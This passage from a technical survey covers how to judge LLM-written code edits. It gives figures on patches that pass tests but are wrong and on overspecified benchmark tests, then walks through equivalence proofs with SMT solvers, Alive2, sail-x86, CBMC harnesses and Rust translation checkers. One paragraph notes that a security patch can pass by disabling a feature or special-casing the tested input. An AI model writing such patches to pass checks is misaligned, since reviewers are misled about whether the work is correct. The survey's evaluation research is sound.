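CodeLlama, GPT-4o and four other models broke 26% of refactorings on average, but several of these models are now old, so the figure may not apply to current ones. The late-2026 measurements mostly cover bug fixes and new features, so they don't provide an updated rate for refactorings.

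Many patches that pass their tests are still wrong. *TestJack* (2026) covers six frontier models on five benchmarks. For each attempt, it generates tests for requirements that the patch might violate, keeps those that the reference patch passes, and re-examines any failure. About 34.4% of the attempts that had counted as correct violated a requirement of the task, and the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. This rate of hidden errors is higher than Yu and colleagues found a year earlier, but the tasks differ and *TestJack* aims its tests at each patch, so the rise doesn't show that newer models make more hidden errors.

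Some of those violations may also be debatable. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), LLMs looked for incorrect patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. They confirmed each one with a counterexample. Two people then judged 15 of these patches without knowing the LLMs' verdicts. One considered 10 incorrect and the other 12.

The hidden-error rate may not fall much as models improve, because the tests stay the same and the faults they catch may be the first to disappear. Suppose an older model breaks 30 of 100 edits and the tests miss 6 of them. Of the 76 edits that pass, 7.9% are wrong. A newer model breaks only 10, but the tests miss 5, so 5.3% of the 95 passing edits are wrong. The number of broken edits fell by two thirds, but the hidden-error rate fell by only one third because the share of broken edits that the tests miss rose from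 20% to 50%.

The old miss rates are therefore poor predictions for current models and may well be too low. An evaluator can still expect that a non-trivial share of passing edits will be wrong, and that tests will tend to miss the same kinds of differences.

### The differences that tests missed

Yu and colleagues took 100 of the patches they had rejected and sorted them by cause. In 47, the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but not the edge cases. Seven had type mismatches, 6 had boundary errors, 1 had an off-by-one error, and the remaining 4 fell outside these categories. Sorting patches by what would have exposed the difference is more useful for choosing further tests. The first four examples below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last two are illustrations.

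| What the tests left out | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare values | A setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn can be a fraction between 0 and 1. The patch stops the reported error but raises another for some fractions. |
| Boundaries | SymPy converts a tuple to text. The patch and the developers' fix give different results for an empty tuple. |
| Other callers and related functions | A Django patch changes how the framework encodes session data in an old format. An existing function can no longer decode it. |
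| Exceptions | A SymPy patch catches an error type whose name the file never defines. The mistake has no effect until an exception reaches that line. |
| Concurrency | Two threads update the same cache entry, and the edit has removed the lock. |
| Resource use | The edit returns the right answer but never closes the file it opened. |

The reference can also be wrong. The developers' fix turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python, while the LLM's patch leaves out the comma. A differential test would report the patch as different even though the error is in the developers' fix.

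Tests of related functions matter most when the edit removes something. A security patch can stop a crash by disabling the feature that crashed or by adding a special case for the one input in the test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a benchmark that checks only whether the supplied tests pass cannot distinguish such a patch from one a maintainer would accept.

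None of these studies counts concurrency faults, so they provide little evidence of how common such faults are. ProbeGen requires deterministic code, and a test that calls a function once from a single thread will not expose a missing lock.

There is some evidence on resource use, at least for memory. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that looks only for crashes and memory errors and needs no expected outputs. Older repair tools had produced 427 patches that passed their tests but were known to be faulty, and Opad rejected 321 of them. Running the existing tests under a memory checker is therefore an easy step to add for C and C++ code.

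### Valid edits that tests reject

Tests can also reject a correct patch when they require a detail that the task never stated, such as the name of a new function or the wording of a message. Such tests are called overspecified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tasks as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark in February. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description didn't mention.

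One task asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams drawn by the code checker pylint. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task. A working patch that gives its function a different name therefore fails before any test runs. Another task describes one fault in a SymPy function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of all 500.

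OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. For example, the tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. Contamination and overspecified tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply the unstated detail, while an equally good patch without it fails.

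OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers had found 34.1%. Overly strict tests were among the main causes. Tests that were too weak were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

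In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) looked for overspecified tests in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked each model whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail the tests. A task counted as overspecified if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks.

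In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0" for such a date, but this requirement isn't in the task description. A patch that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the unstated requirements in the tests, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. These patches had passed the tests of existing behaviour and failed only the tests for the fix itself. With the looser tests, 1,331 (61%) passed.

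More patches will pass a looser test whether or not the original was too strict, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They forced the LLM to loosen a requirement in 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, which suggests the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong for the same reason, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were valid.

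If all 1,331 counted as successes, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points, compared with the average loss of 14.56 points under SWE-ABS. The two errors partly cancel out in a benchmark score, but either one can still mislead someone deciding whether to accept a particular patch.

### Both errors in the same tests

Making tests stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for tests written by recent coding agents. Their benchmark has 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. An agent sees the bug report and the faulty code and writes tests, which Lu and colleagues run on all the patches.

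| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject the largest number of incorrect patches but also fail to accept half of the correct ones. The last column is a strict measure because the tests must fail on the faulty code, pass with the reference fix and classify every other patch correctly, so one wrong result in about 130 fails the task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that were easy for most agents.

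The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from each benchmark's official tests, which can be wrong. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The bug report specifies neither behaviour, so at least the first disagreement may not be the agent's mistake.

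Refactoring avoids much of this trouble because the old code defines the expected behavior in detail. If the original returns "0-0-0" for an impossible date, the refactored version should too. A differential test can still raise a false alarm, usually because of a bad input or a fault in the reference.

A testing tool can report differences very often without proper constraints on its inputs. When Allamanis and Yin gave Hypothesis only the argument types, it reported a difference for 72% of the programs that had passed their unit tests.

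More careful reference-based testing does much better. Wu and colleagues recount an experiment that used automatically generated tests to compare 638 patches for Java programs with the developers' fixes. The tests flagged 16 of the 257 patches that people had labelled correct. On inspection, 10 of the 16 turned out to be faulty and 6 were false alarms, so for this method at least, an alarm was usually worth investigating even when reviewers had approved the patch. The tests missed 107 of the 381 patches that people had labelled incorrect, which is more than a quarter.

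## Proving equivalence with an SMT solver

An SMT solver doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs, because it treats the input as an unknown. The check has five steps:

1. Represent the input with variables, and use the same variables for both programs.
2. Translate each program into a formula that gives its result in terms of those variables.
3. Add the preconditions as further formulas.
4. Assert that the two results differ.
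5. Ask the solver for values that satisfy all the formulas at once.

The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) with a counterexample, or "unsat" if no counterexample exists among the inputs that the formulas describe. If it returns "unknown" or times out, the result is inconclusive.

*Proving equivalence of two functions using CBMC and Z3 SMT-solver* applies these steps to a C function that checks whether a character is a digit in any of 15 Unicode ranges. The original checks the ranges one by one, while the faster version returns as soon as the character is too small for the next range. Z3, CVC4 and Boolector all returned "unsat". Changing any constant in the functions lets a solver find a character on which they differ.

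### The array search at length three

At length three, the input to the scan and the binary search consists of four 32-bit integers: a0, a1, a2 and x. Following each function through its branches gives its result as a single expression, where `c ? p : q` means p if c holds and q otherwise:

```
sorted:  a0 <= a1  and  a1 <= a2

scan:    r1 = (a0 == x) ? 0
            : (a1 == x) ? 1
            : (a2 == x) ? 2 : -1

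search:  r2 = (a1 == x) ? 1
            : (a1 <  x) ? ((a2 == x) ? 2 : -1)
            :             ((a0 == x) ? 0 : -1)

query:   sorted  and  r1 != r2
```

One solution is a0 = 5, a1 = 5, a2 = 9 and x = 5, which makes r1 = 0 and r2 = 1. This is the earlier counterexample, [5, 5, 9]. Every solution has a0 = a1 = x, and a solver could also return [0, 0, 0] with x = 0. Symbolic execution examined eight combined paths to reach the same result, while this single query covers all eight.

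Running both functions on any input the solver returns is worthwhile because a mistake in the translation can produce a false alarm. For example, solvers have separate operators for signed and unsigned comparison. If the sortedness condition used the signed operator and the formula for the search used the unsigned one, the formula would treat −1 as 4,294,967,295. On [−1, 0, 1] with x = −1, it would then give −1, although the real function returns 0.

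Changing the comparison rule requires changing a line of the query. If `<` replaces `<=` in the sortedness condition, repeated values are excluded and the solver returns "unsat". It also returns "unsat" if the last line asserts that the results fail the any-match test.

Now suppose the LLM sees the counterexample and writes a search that finds the leftmost match:

```c
int leftmost(const int a[], int n, int x) {
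    int lo = 0, hi = n;
    while (lo < hi) {
        int mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < x) lo = mid + 1;
        else            hi = mid;
    }
    return (lo < n && a[lo] == x) ? lo : -1;
}
```

At length three, its result is:

```
leftmost: r3 = (a1 < x) ? ((a2 == x) ? 2 : -1)
             : (a0 < x) ? ((a1 == x) ? 1 : -1)
             :            ((a0 == x) ? 0 : -1)
```

The query "sorted and r1 != r3" has no solution, which three cases are enough to show:

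- If a1 < x, then a0 < x too, because the array is sorted. The scan passes over both elements, and both functions return 2 if a2 equals x and −1 otherwise.
- If a0 < x ≤ a1, the scan passes over a0. Both functions return 1 if a1 equals x. Otherwise a1 and a2 are both larger than x, and both functions return −1.
- If x ≤ a0, both functions return 0 if a0 equals x. Otherwise every element is larger than x, and both return −1.

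An "unsat" answer therefore proves that the new search matches the scan on all 6 × 10³⁷ valid inputs of length three. The proof doesn't cover inputs of length four, which need their own formulas.

### How integers become circuits

The arithmetic in the formulas has to match the machine's. The first binary search computes its midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2. With unbounded integers, a solver could prove that this midpoint always lies between lo and hi. With 32-bit integers, lo = hi = 2³⁰ is a counterexample, because the sum is one more than the largest value and usually wraps round to a negative number. The talk *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, 2025) uses this overflow as an example of a bug that went undetected for more than 20 years. The leftmost search avoids the overflow by computing lo + (hi − lo) / 2.

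For this reason, solvers usually represent machine integers as bit-vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits. The standard way to solve formulas over bit-vectors is bit-blasting, which turns each bit into a true-or-false variable and each operation into a circuit of logic gates. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, then searches for values that satisfy the whole circuit. In the array query, the four integers become 128 variables, and the test a0 == x compares 32 pairs of bits.

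Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 small circuits called full adders, each of which adds two bits and a carry. Multiplication follows the schoolbook method, multiplying each bit of one number by each bit of the other to give 1,024 one-bit products. A grid of roughly as many full adders then sums these products. Division and remainder also need large circuits. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar (2024) report that bit-blasting can perform poorly on arithmetic at only 32 bits.

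The circuit is hard for a SAT solver partly because it hides the algebra. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since SAT solvers often handle millions of variables. A person can see at once that (xy)z = x(yz), but a SAT solver has to derive it from thousands of gates. *Scaling Program Synthesis Based Technology Mapping with Equality Saturation* (2024) tested solvers at different bit widths on a query about splitting one multiplication into narrower ones. Most solvers succeeded up to about 12 bits but abruptly began to fail beyond that.

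Liew (2026) proved in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* that better search strategies cannot remove this obstacle. When a modern SAT solver answers "unsat", it has in effect built a proof in a system called resolution, which repeatedly combines two simple statements into a third. For n-bit numbers, every resolution proof of (xy)z = x(yz) needs at least 2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4)) steps, which eventually exceeds any power of n. The result covers the standard multiplier circuits. It describes how proof length grows with n but gives no usable figure for 32 bits, so the practical evidence still comes from experiments.

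Proving that xy = yx is easier in theory, because resolution proofs of polynomial size exist. But the best known bound on their size grows like n⁶ log n, and for n = 32, n⁶ alone is about a billion. Liew also cites experiments in which solvers failed to find these proofs even with substantial guidance.

Solvers therefore avoid passing multiplication to the SAT solver where possible. Z3, cvc5 and Bitwuzla rewrite products into a standard form before bit-blasting, so an edit that only reorders or regroups factors should cause no difficulty. Niemetz and colleagues also begin by replacing each product with an unknown value. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. If the solver returns a solution with an impossible product, such as 3 × 6 = 1, their method adds a fact that excludes it, for instance that a product is odd only if both factors are odd. It bit-blasts the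 product only as a last resort.

### Loops, memory, floating point and library calls

To handle a loop, a tool copies the loop body a fixed number of times, as bounded model checkers do. Other features of real code need their own translations, which can take a lot of work. One example is *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a tool that compares two versions of a function in LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift produce before generating machine code.

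Memory operations are hard to verify because two pointers may refer to the same place. Suppose a function stores 1 through pointer p, stores 2 through pointer q, and then returns the value at p. An LLM might simplify the last step to `return 1`, which is wrong if p and q are equal, because the original then returns 2. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) explains that without further information a verifier must assume that each memory access could touch any live object. With ten objects and six accesses, this gives a million combinations. Alive2 represents a pointer as the number of a memory block plus a position inside it, and splits every multi-byte read or write into single bytes.

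Solvers have a standard set of floating-point operations, and most of LLVM's correspond directly to one of them. The remainder operation is an exception because LLVM and the solvers round differently when computing it. To allow for harmless rounding differences, the evaluator has to include a tolerance in the assertion that the results differ.

The simplest way to handle a library call is to assume only that the function gives equal results for equal arguments and equal memory. This is enough if the edit doesn't change the calls. It fails if the edit replaces one call with another, as LLVM does when it turns a `printf` of a fixed string into `puts`. Alive2 has special rules for 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM has some information about. When a counterexample depends on a feature that Alive2 only approximates, Alive2 names the feature instead of reporting an error, which avoids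 false alarms but leaves the pair undecided.

### Alive2 and compiler rewrites

Alive2 checks refinement, a one-way form of equivalence in which the new program does only what the old one could have done. It needs this weaker relation because some operations, such as division by zero, have undefined behaviour, meaning that the language allows any result. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that returns x / y and a new version that returns 8888 if y is 0 and x / y otherwise. The new version refines the old one, since the old one could do anything when y was 0. The reverse change is not a refinement, because it replaces a definite answer with undefined behaviour. An evaluator who wants equivalence can use Alive2 to check both directions.

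The translation has to treat cases like division by zero explicitly. In the standard language for SMT solvers, unsigned bit-vector division by zero gives the largest unsigned number. If a tool copied C's division into a formula without adding a condition for a zero divisor, it could prove a claim about a result that C leaves undefined.

Alive2 is a tool for compiler developers, but it can also compare two versions of a C function once a compiler has translated both to LLVM IR. It compares one function at a time, so it cannot check an edit that moves code between functions.

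Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, which normally pass, and reported 47 new bugs. In one, LLVM regrouped a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, as (a + c) + (b + d). For 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original additions all stay between −128 and 127, but a + c is 200, which overflows. LLVM had wrongly kept the flag that marks the additions as never overflowing.

Real programs are harder to verify than unit tests. The 2021 experiments also covered five C programs, including the SQLite database, and compared functions before and after the compiler's optimisations. Of about 24,200 pairs with a recorded outcome, Alive2 proved 22% and found errors in 0.3%. It ran out of time or memory on another 25%, and the remaining 53% used features that it did not support. Alive2 has had five years of development since then, so these shares may be out of date. Raising the solver's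 time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%, which suggests that allowing more time rarely helps.

In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Alive2 again in September 2026 on 60 loop-free rewrites with fixed-width integers, allowing two hours for each.

| Rewrites | Number | Settled by Alive2 | Time for those settled |
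|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy for Alive2 | 15 | 15 proved | under 1 second each |
| Valid, hard for solvers | 15 | 5 proved | median about 16 minutes |
| Invalid, both kinds | 30 | 29 refuted | median 0.1 seconds |

Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid rewrites, but this rate should not be taken as an estimate for ordinary code, because half of the sample consisted of rewrites that Alive2 could already settle within ten seconds and the other half of deliberately difficult ones. Among the difficult rewrites, Alive2 proved 5 of the 15 valid ones and refuted 14 of the 15 invalid ones. A refutation needs only one input on which the two versions differ, whereas a proof has to rule out every such input. A time-out is therefore weak evidence that an edit is correct, but not a proof. Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, proved all 30 valid rewrites by having an LLM write proofs in Lean.

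Alive2 can fail to verify even a simple rewrite, such as replacing the unsigned integer comparison (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true". An LLM would make this edit if it deleted the check `if (x / y * y > x) fail();` as dead code. The rewrite is correct because integer division rounds down, so the product never exceeds x and cannot overflow. For example, 17 / 5 is 3, and 3 · 5 is 15. If y is 0, the original is undefined and any replacement is allowed. At 32 bits, however, the solver's formula contains a division circuit feeding a multiplication circuit, and Alive2 found no answer in two hours. Exhaustive testing would prove the 8-bit version, but that proof does not carry over to 32 bits.

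An equivalence proof is also limited by what the translation leaves out. Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known compiler bugs, and it missed seven. Five violated an assumption in its model of memory, one involved an infinite loop, and one needed about 65,000 loop iterations to appear. While developing Alive2, they also found six bugs that could make the solver, Z3, give a wrong answer. Running a second solver on an important query is an easy precaution.

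Researchers already use Alive2 to judge LLM-written code. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to add missing optimisations to LLVM. One task was to recognise that shifting 4 right by x places leaves a 1 in the last bit only if x is 2. LLVM's usual tests rarely expose the agents' typical mistakes. They also compare the text of the output, so they can reject a correct patch whose output has b + a where the developers' version has a + b. Xu and colleagues therefore ran each patched compiler on many variants of the test code and checked the results with Alive2. They excluded inconclusive results, so their success rates apply only to code that Alive2 could decide.

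### An LLM's machine code under test

*sail-x86* (Ueyama and Shinagawa, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to an ordinary performance edit. sail-x86 is a formal description of the instructions of x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Ueyama and Shinagawa collected handwritten machine-level code from seven widely used programs, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and Linux, and divided it into jump-free blocks of 4 to 60 instructions. They asked GPT-6 Astra to shorten the 5,446 blocks that their method could handle.

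GPT-6 Astra proposed shorter versions of 789 blocks and classified the rest as impossible to shorten. For each proposal, sail-x86 supplied formulas for the old and new code, both starting from the same unknown state. A solver then searched for a starting state from which the two versions would leave different contents in memory or different values in the registers and flags that later code might read.

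| Outcome | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 714 | 90.5% |
| Refuted with a counterexample | 41 | 5.2% |
| Unresolved within the 60-second limits | 29 | 3.7% |
| Not valid assembly code | 5 | 0.6% |

The proved rewrites removed 1,436 of the 12,186 instructions in their blocks. Of the 41 refuted proposals, 39 deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, the register that marks the top of the program's call stack. Nothing later in the block reads this register, but the code after the block depends on it. A comparison rule that ignored the stack pointer could have accepted these edits.

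Ueyama and Shinagawa ran a similar experiment that produced examples of each result. In one example, the LLM rewrote code from an image library. The original code enlarges a picture by computing ⌊(3s + l + 1) / 4⌋ for each sample s and its left neighbour l, and uses a similar formula for the right neighbour. The LLM replaced 27 instructions with 13 by averaging s with l, rounding up, and then averaging the result with s, rounding down. For s = 10 and l = 5, the two averages are 8 and 9, and the original formula also gives 9. The solver proved that the old and new code agree on all inputs.

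The code in the refuted example should compute a · b / 255 for two 8-bit numbers. The original rounds down, while the LLM used a well-known shortcut that rounds to the nearest integer. With a = 128 and b = 1, the original returns 0 and the LLM's version returns 1. Ordinary testing would have caught this too, because the versions differ on nearly half of all inputs. The unresolved example involved a special kind of 128-bit multiplication in Linux's encryption code, which again produces a very large circuit.

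A success rate of 90% is unlikely to hold for whole functions, because blocks without jumps are particularly easy for a solver and the experiment excluded floating-point arithmetic and stack operations. The proofs also assume that sail-x86 describes the processor correctly. Ueyama and Shinagawa checked this with about 140,000 differential tests on each of two real processors. In one case, the model left the upper half of a register unchanged after a shift by zero places, as Intel's manual specified, but real processors clear it. Intel has since corrected the manual.

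The project also used the solver to check a refactoring. The first version of sail-x86 followed the manual closely and contained many branches, which slow the analysis. An LLM replaced as many as it could with branch-free arithmetic. For example, "0 if x < y, otherwise x − y" became a subtraction followed by a bit mask. The new code often looked too different to check easily by eye, so Ueyama and Shinagawa proved 509 equivalences covering all 138 rewrites. With the refactored model, the share of blocks that the analysis could finish within 60 seconds rose from 76% to 92%. The proofs compare copies of the old and new expressions, so a developer who later changes the model must also update the copies.

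## Checking equivalence with a model checker

The formulas for the array search in the previous section cover only arrays of length three, and somebody had to derive them by hand. A model checker builds such formulas from the source code and can cover every length up to a limit in one run.

In its original form, model checking explores every state that a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds throughout. Clarke's *Model Checking* dates the method to the early 1980s, when Clarke, Emerson and Sistla developed it for concurrent systems and Queille and Sifakis independently developed a similar one in Grenoble. To compare two programs, an evaluator treats them as one system that receives the same events and checks the property that their responses always match.

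In the faulty turnstile example from earlier, the original has two states and the edit has three, so there are six combined states, of which four are reachable. In one of these, the original is locked while the edit is still unlocked, so the next push gives different responses. The checker reports the events that lead to the mismatch: coin, coin, push, push. Unlike the W-method, a model checker doesn't need an assumed limit on the number of states, because it reads the states from the code.

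Ordinary programs have far more states. Four 32-bit variables allow 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, and each further variable multiplies this by about four billion, a growth called state explosion. Many loops also have no fixed limit on their iterations. Software tools therefore usually check only runs up to a chosen number of iterations, and describe those runs with a formula instead of visiting states one by one. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) explains how CBMC does this for C programs. CBMC copies out each loop's body up to the chosen number of times, translates the result into a formula and passes it to a SAT or SMT solver. Any solution describes a run that violates an assertion.

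### A harness for the array search

The evaluator writes a short program, called a harness, that calls both functions on the same unknown input and asserts that the results match. For the array search it could be:

```c
#define MAX 3
int nondet_int(void);        /* returns any integer */

int main(void) {
    int a[MAX];              /* no initial values, so any contents */
    int n = nondet_int(), x = nondet_int();
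    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= n && n <= MAX);
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        __CPROVER_assume(a[i-1] <= a[i]);
    assert(scan(a, n, x) == search(a, n, x));
}
```

The `assume` lines state the preconditions, and CBMC ignores every run that violates one. With `MAX` set to 2, the check passes, which proves that the scan and the binary search agree on all sorted arrays of up to two elements. With `MAX` set to 3, it fails, and CBMC can print a counterexample such as [5, 5, 9] with x = 5, along with the steps each function takes. If `leftmost`, the corrected search from the previous section, replaces `search`, the check passes with `MAX` set to 3.

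*Proving equivalence of two functions using CBMC and Z3 SMT-solver* uses the same kind of harness for its Unicode digit functions. These functions contain no loops, so the pass covers every input without any bound. After a change to one constant, CBMC returned character 2,534, the start of one of the 15 ranges.

A harness can also pass without testing anything. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on an absolute-value function that contains no assertions, and it reports "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". With overflow checks on, CBMC finds that the function fails on −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer. Contradictory assumptions also make a harness pass, because they leave no runs to check. An easy way to detect this is to add `assert(0)` at the end of the harness, which should fail. If it passes, no input reaches that line.

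The order of the lines also matters. Kroening and colleagues point out that an assumption affects only the assertions after it. If the assumption that the array is sorted came after the comparison, CBMC could report the unsorted array [7, 5] as a counterexample.

### Loop unrolling and the unwinding assertion

CBMC handles a loop by replacing it with nested copies of its body. With two copies, the scan becomes:

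```c
i = 0;
if (i < n) {
    if (a[i] == x) return i;
    i++;
    if (i < n) {
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
        i++;
        assert(!(i < n));    /* unwinding assertion */
    }
}
return -1;
```

The last assertion tests whether two copies were enough. It holds for arrays of up to two elements but can fail for three, because the scan may need a third iteration. The evaluator then has to raise the bound.

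Without unwinding assertions, CBMC ignores runs that need more loop iterations than the limit allows, so it can miss a difference. Suppose the evaluator sets `MAX` to 3 but allows only one copy of each loop body. The harness loop that requires the array to be sorted needs two iterations for three elements, so CBMC would drop every array of length three and the faulty edit would pass. An evaluator can avoid this by confirming that these assertions are on before relying on a pass.

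CBMC's setting for the loop bound also counts the final test of the loop condition, so a loop with 100 iterations needs a setting of 101, according to the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*. Kroening and colleagues therefore use a setting of 6 for a binary search of 16 elements, which takes at most five iterations. Their check proves that this setting is sufficient and that the search never reads outside the array, but it doesn't test whether the search returns the right index. The check would pass even if a caller used arrays in ascending order, although the code is written for descending ones.

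Other tools' verdicts show whether the bound limited the check. CPAchecker's bounded mode returns TRUE only if it has fully unrolled every loop, as *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains. If it finds no violation but some loop could run longer, it returns UNKNOWN. It can also start with a bound of 0 and raise it by one each time, which is a good way to look for differences because small bounds take little computation.

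Even with every loop fully unrolled, the proof covers only the inputs that the harness allows. If `MAX` is 16, the proof does not cover arrays of 17 elements. This harness therefore cannot detect the overflow in `lo + hi`, which needs more than 2³⁰ elements.

The cost of raising the bound depends on the code. In a bachelor's thesis, Frânculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, measured CBMC's running time on several small programs:

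| Bound | Bubble sort | In-place merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 0.8 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 50 | 6.5 seconds | 51 minutes |
| 100 | 33 seconds | timed out |

When the bound rose from 20 to 50, the number of variables in the merge sort formula grew about sixfold, while the running time grew 74-fold. The thesis lists the same formula sizes for a program that converts linked lists, so one of the two sets of results may be mislabeled, but the steep growth still applies to whichever program was measured.

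Frânculescu found that the computation needed to check binary search rose in proportion to the loop bound, even though the search needs few iterations. CBMC copies the loop body as many times as the bound allows, whether or not the program can reach those copies. The CProver manual describes an option for setting each loop's bound separately. For arrays of up to 100 elements, the scan needs a bound of 101, but the binary search needs only 8.

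A model checker can sometimes prove an assertion for any number of iterations by k-induction. The base case shows that the assertion holds for the first k iterations. The induction step shows that if it has held for k iterations in a row, it also holds in the next. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) automates this in ESBMC, another model checker for C. The method works well if, for example, two versions add the same numbers to their totals in the same order, because totals that are equal before an iteration are equal after it. But the induction step also covers states that the program can never reach, so it can fail even when the assertion is true.

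### VERT and RustAssure on 519 translations

Two tools apply these ideas to programs that an LLM has translated into Rust. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) compares the LLM's translation with a mechanical one that goes through WebAssembly, a low-level format that compilers for many languages can produce. The mechanical version is almost unreadable but should behave like the original. VERT first runs both versions on random inputs, then does a bounded check without unwinding assertions, and finally does a full check with a higher bound and the assertions turned on. Each stage has a limit of 120 seconds. With Claude 2 as the translator, 42% of programs passed the bounded check, but 43 programs, about 3%, passed the full check.

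VERT generates list inputs only up to the length in a sample call, so even a full pass misses any difference that appears only with longer lists.

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution, as UC-KLEE does. One example in the paper is a C function that decodes a character and stores the result through a pointer. If the encoding is invalid, the function should store the first byte unchanged. The LLM's version left out the line that restores this byte, so for the bytes C2 41 it stored 02 instead of C2. The library's own tests check only the return value in such cases, so they could not reveal the mistake.

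RustAssure represents each symbolic result as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, rather than using a solver to check whether the results can differ. Equivalent expressions with different structures, such as x(y + z) and xy + xz, can therefore count as different, and the tool supplies no input that would show whether the difference is real. Bai and Palit chose this comparison because it was simpler to implement, and they plan to explore solvers later.

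*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) tested VERT and RustAssure on GPT-6 Sol's Rust translations of 519 C programs, which averaged 13 lines. VERT had 120 seconds for random tests and another 120 seconds for a bounded check of up to 14 iterations per loop. RustAssure had three hours per function.

| Tool | Validated | Reported a difference | No result |
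|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 158 (30%) | 132 (25%) | 229 (44%) |
| RustAssure | 147 (28%) | 74 (14%) | 298 (57%) |

Most of the reported differences were false alarms. Kim and colleagues' own tool, R2C2, proved 486 of the translations correct in a theorem prover, including 120 of the 132 for which VERT had reported a counterexample. These 120 false alarms had three causes:

- In 65 cases, VERT used invalid inputs. For example, it passed an array together with an unrelated number as its length, so the function read past the end.
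- In 32 cases, VERT required strict equality where refinement was enough. If the C program has undefined behaviour on some input, a Rust version that stops with an error there is acceptable.
- In 23 cases, VERT's preprocessing had changed the program before the comparison, for instance by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

The first two causes are mistakes in the comparison rule, and a longer search would not have fixed them. The line that limits `n` to `MAX` in the array harness prevents the first mistake. RustAssure did no better, since 68 of its 74 reported differences concerned translations that R2C2 proved correct. RustAssure sometimes matched C arguments with the wrong Rust arguments, and it compared unfinished graphs after a time-out.

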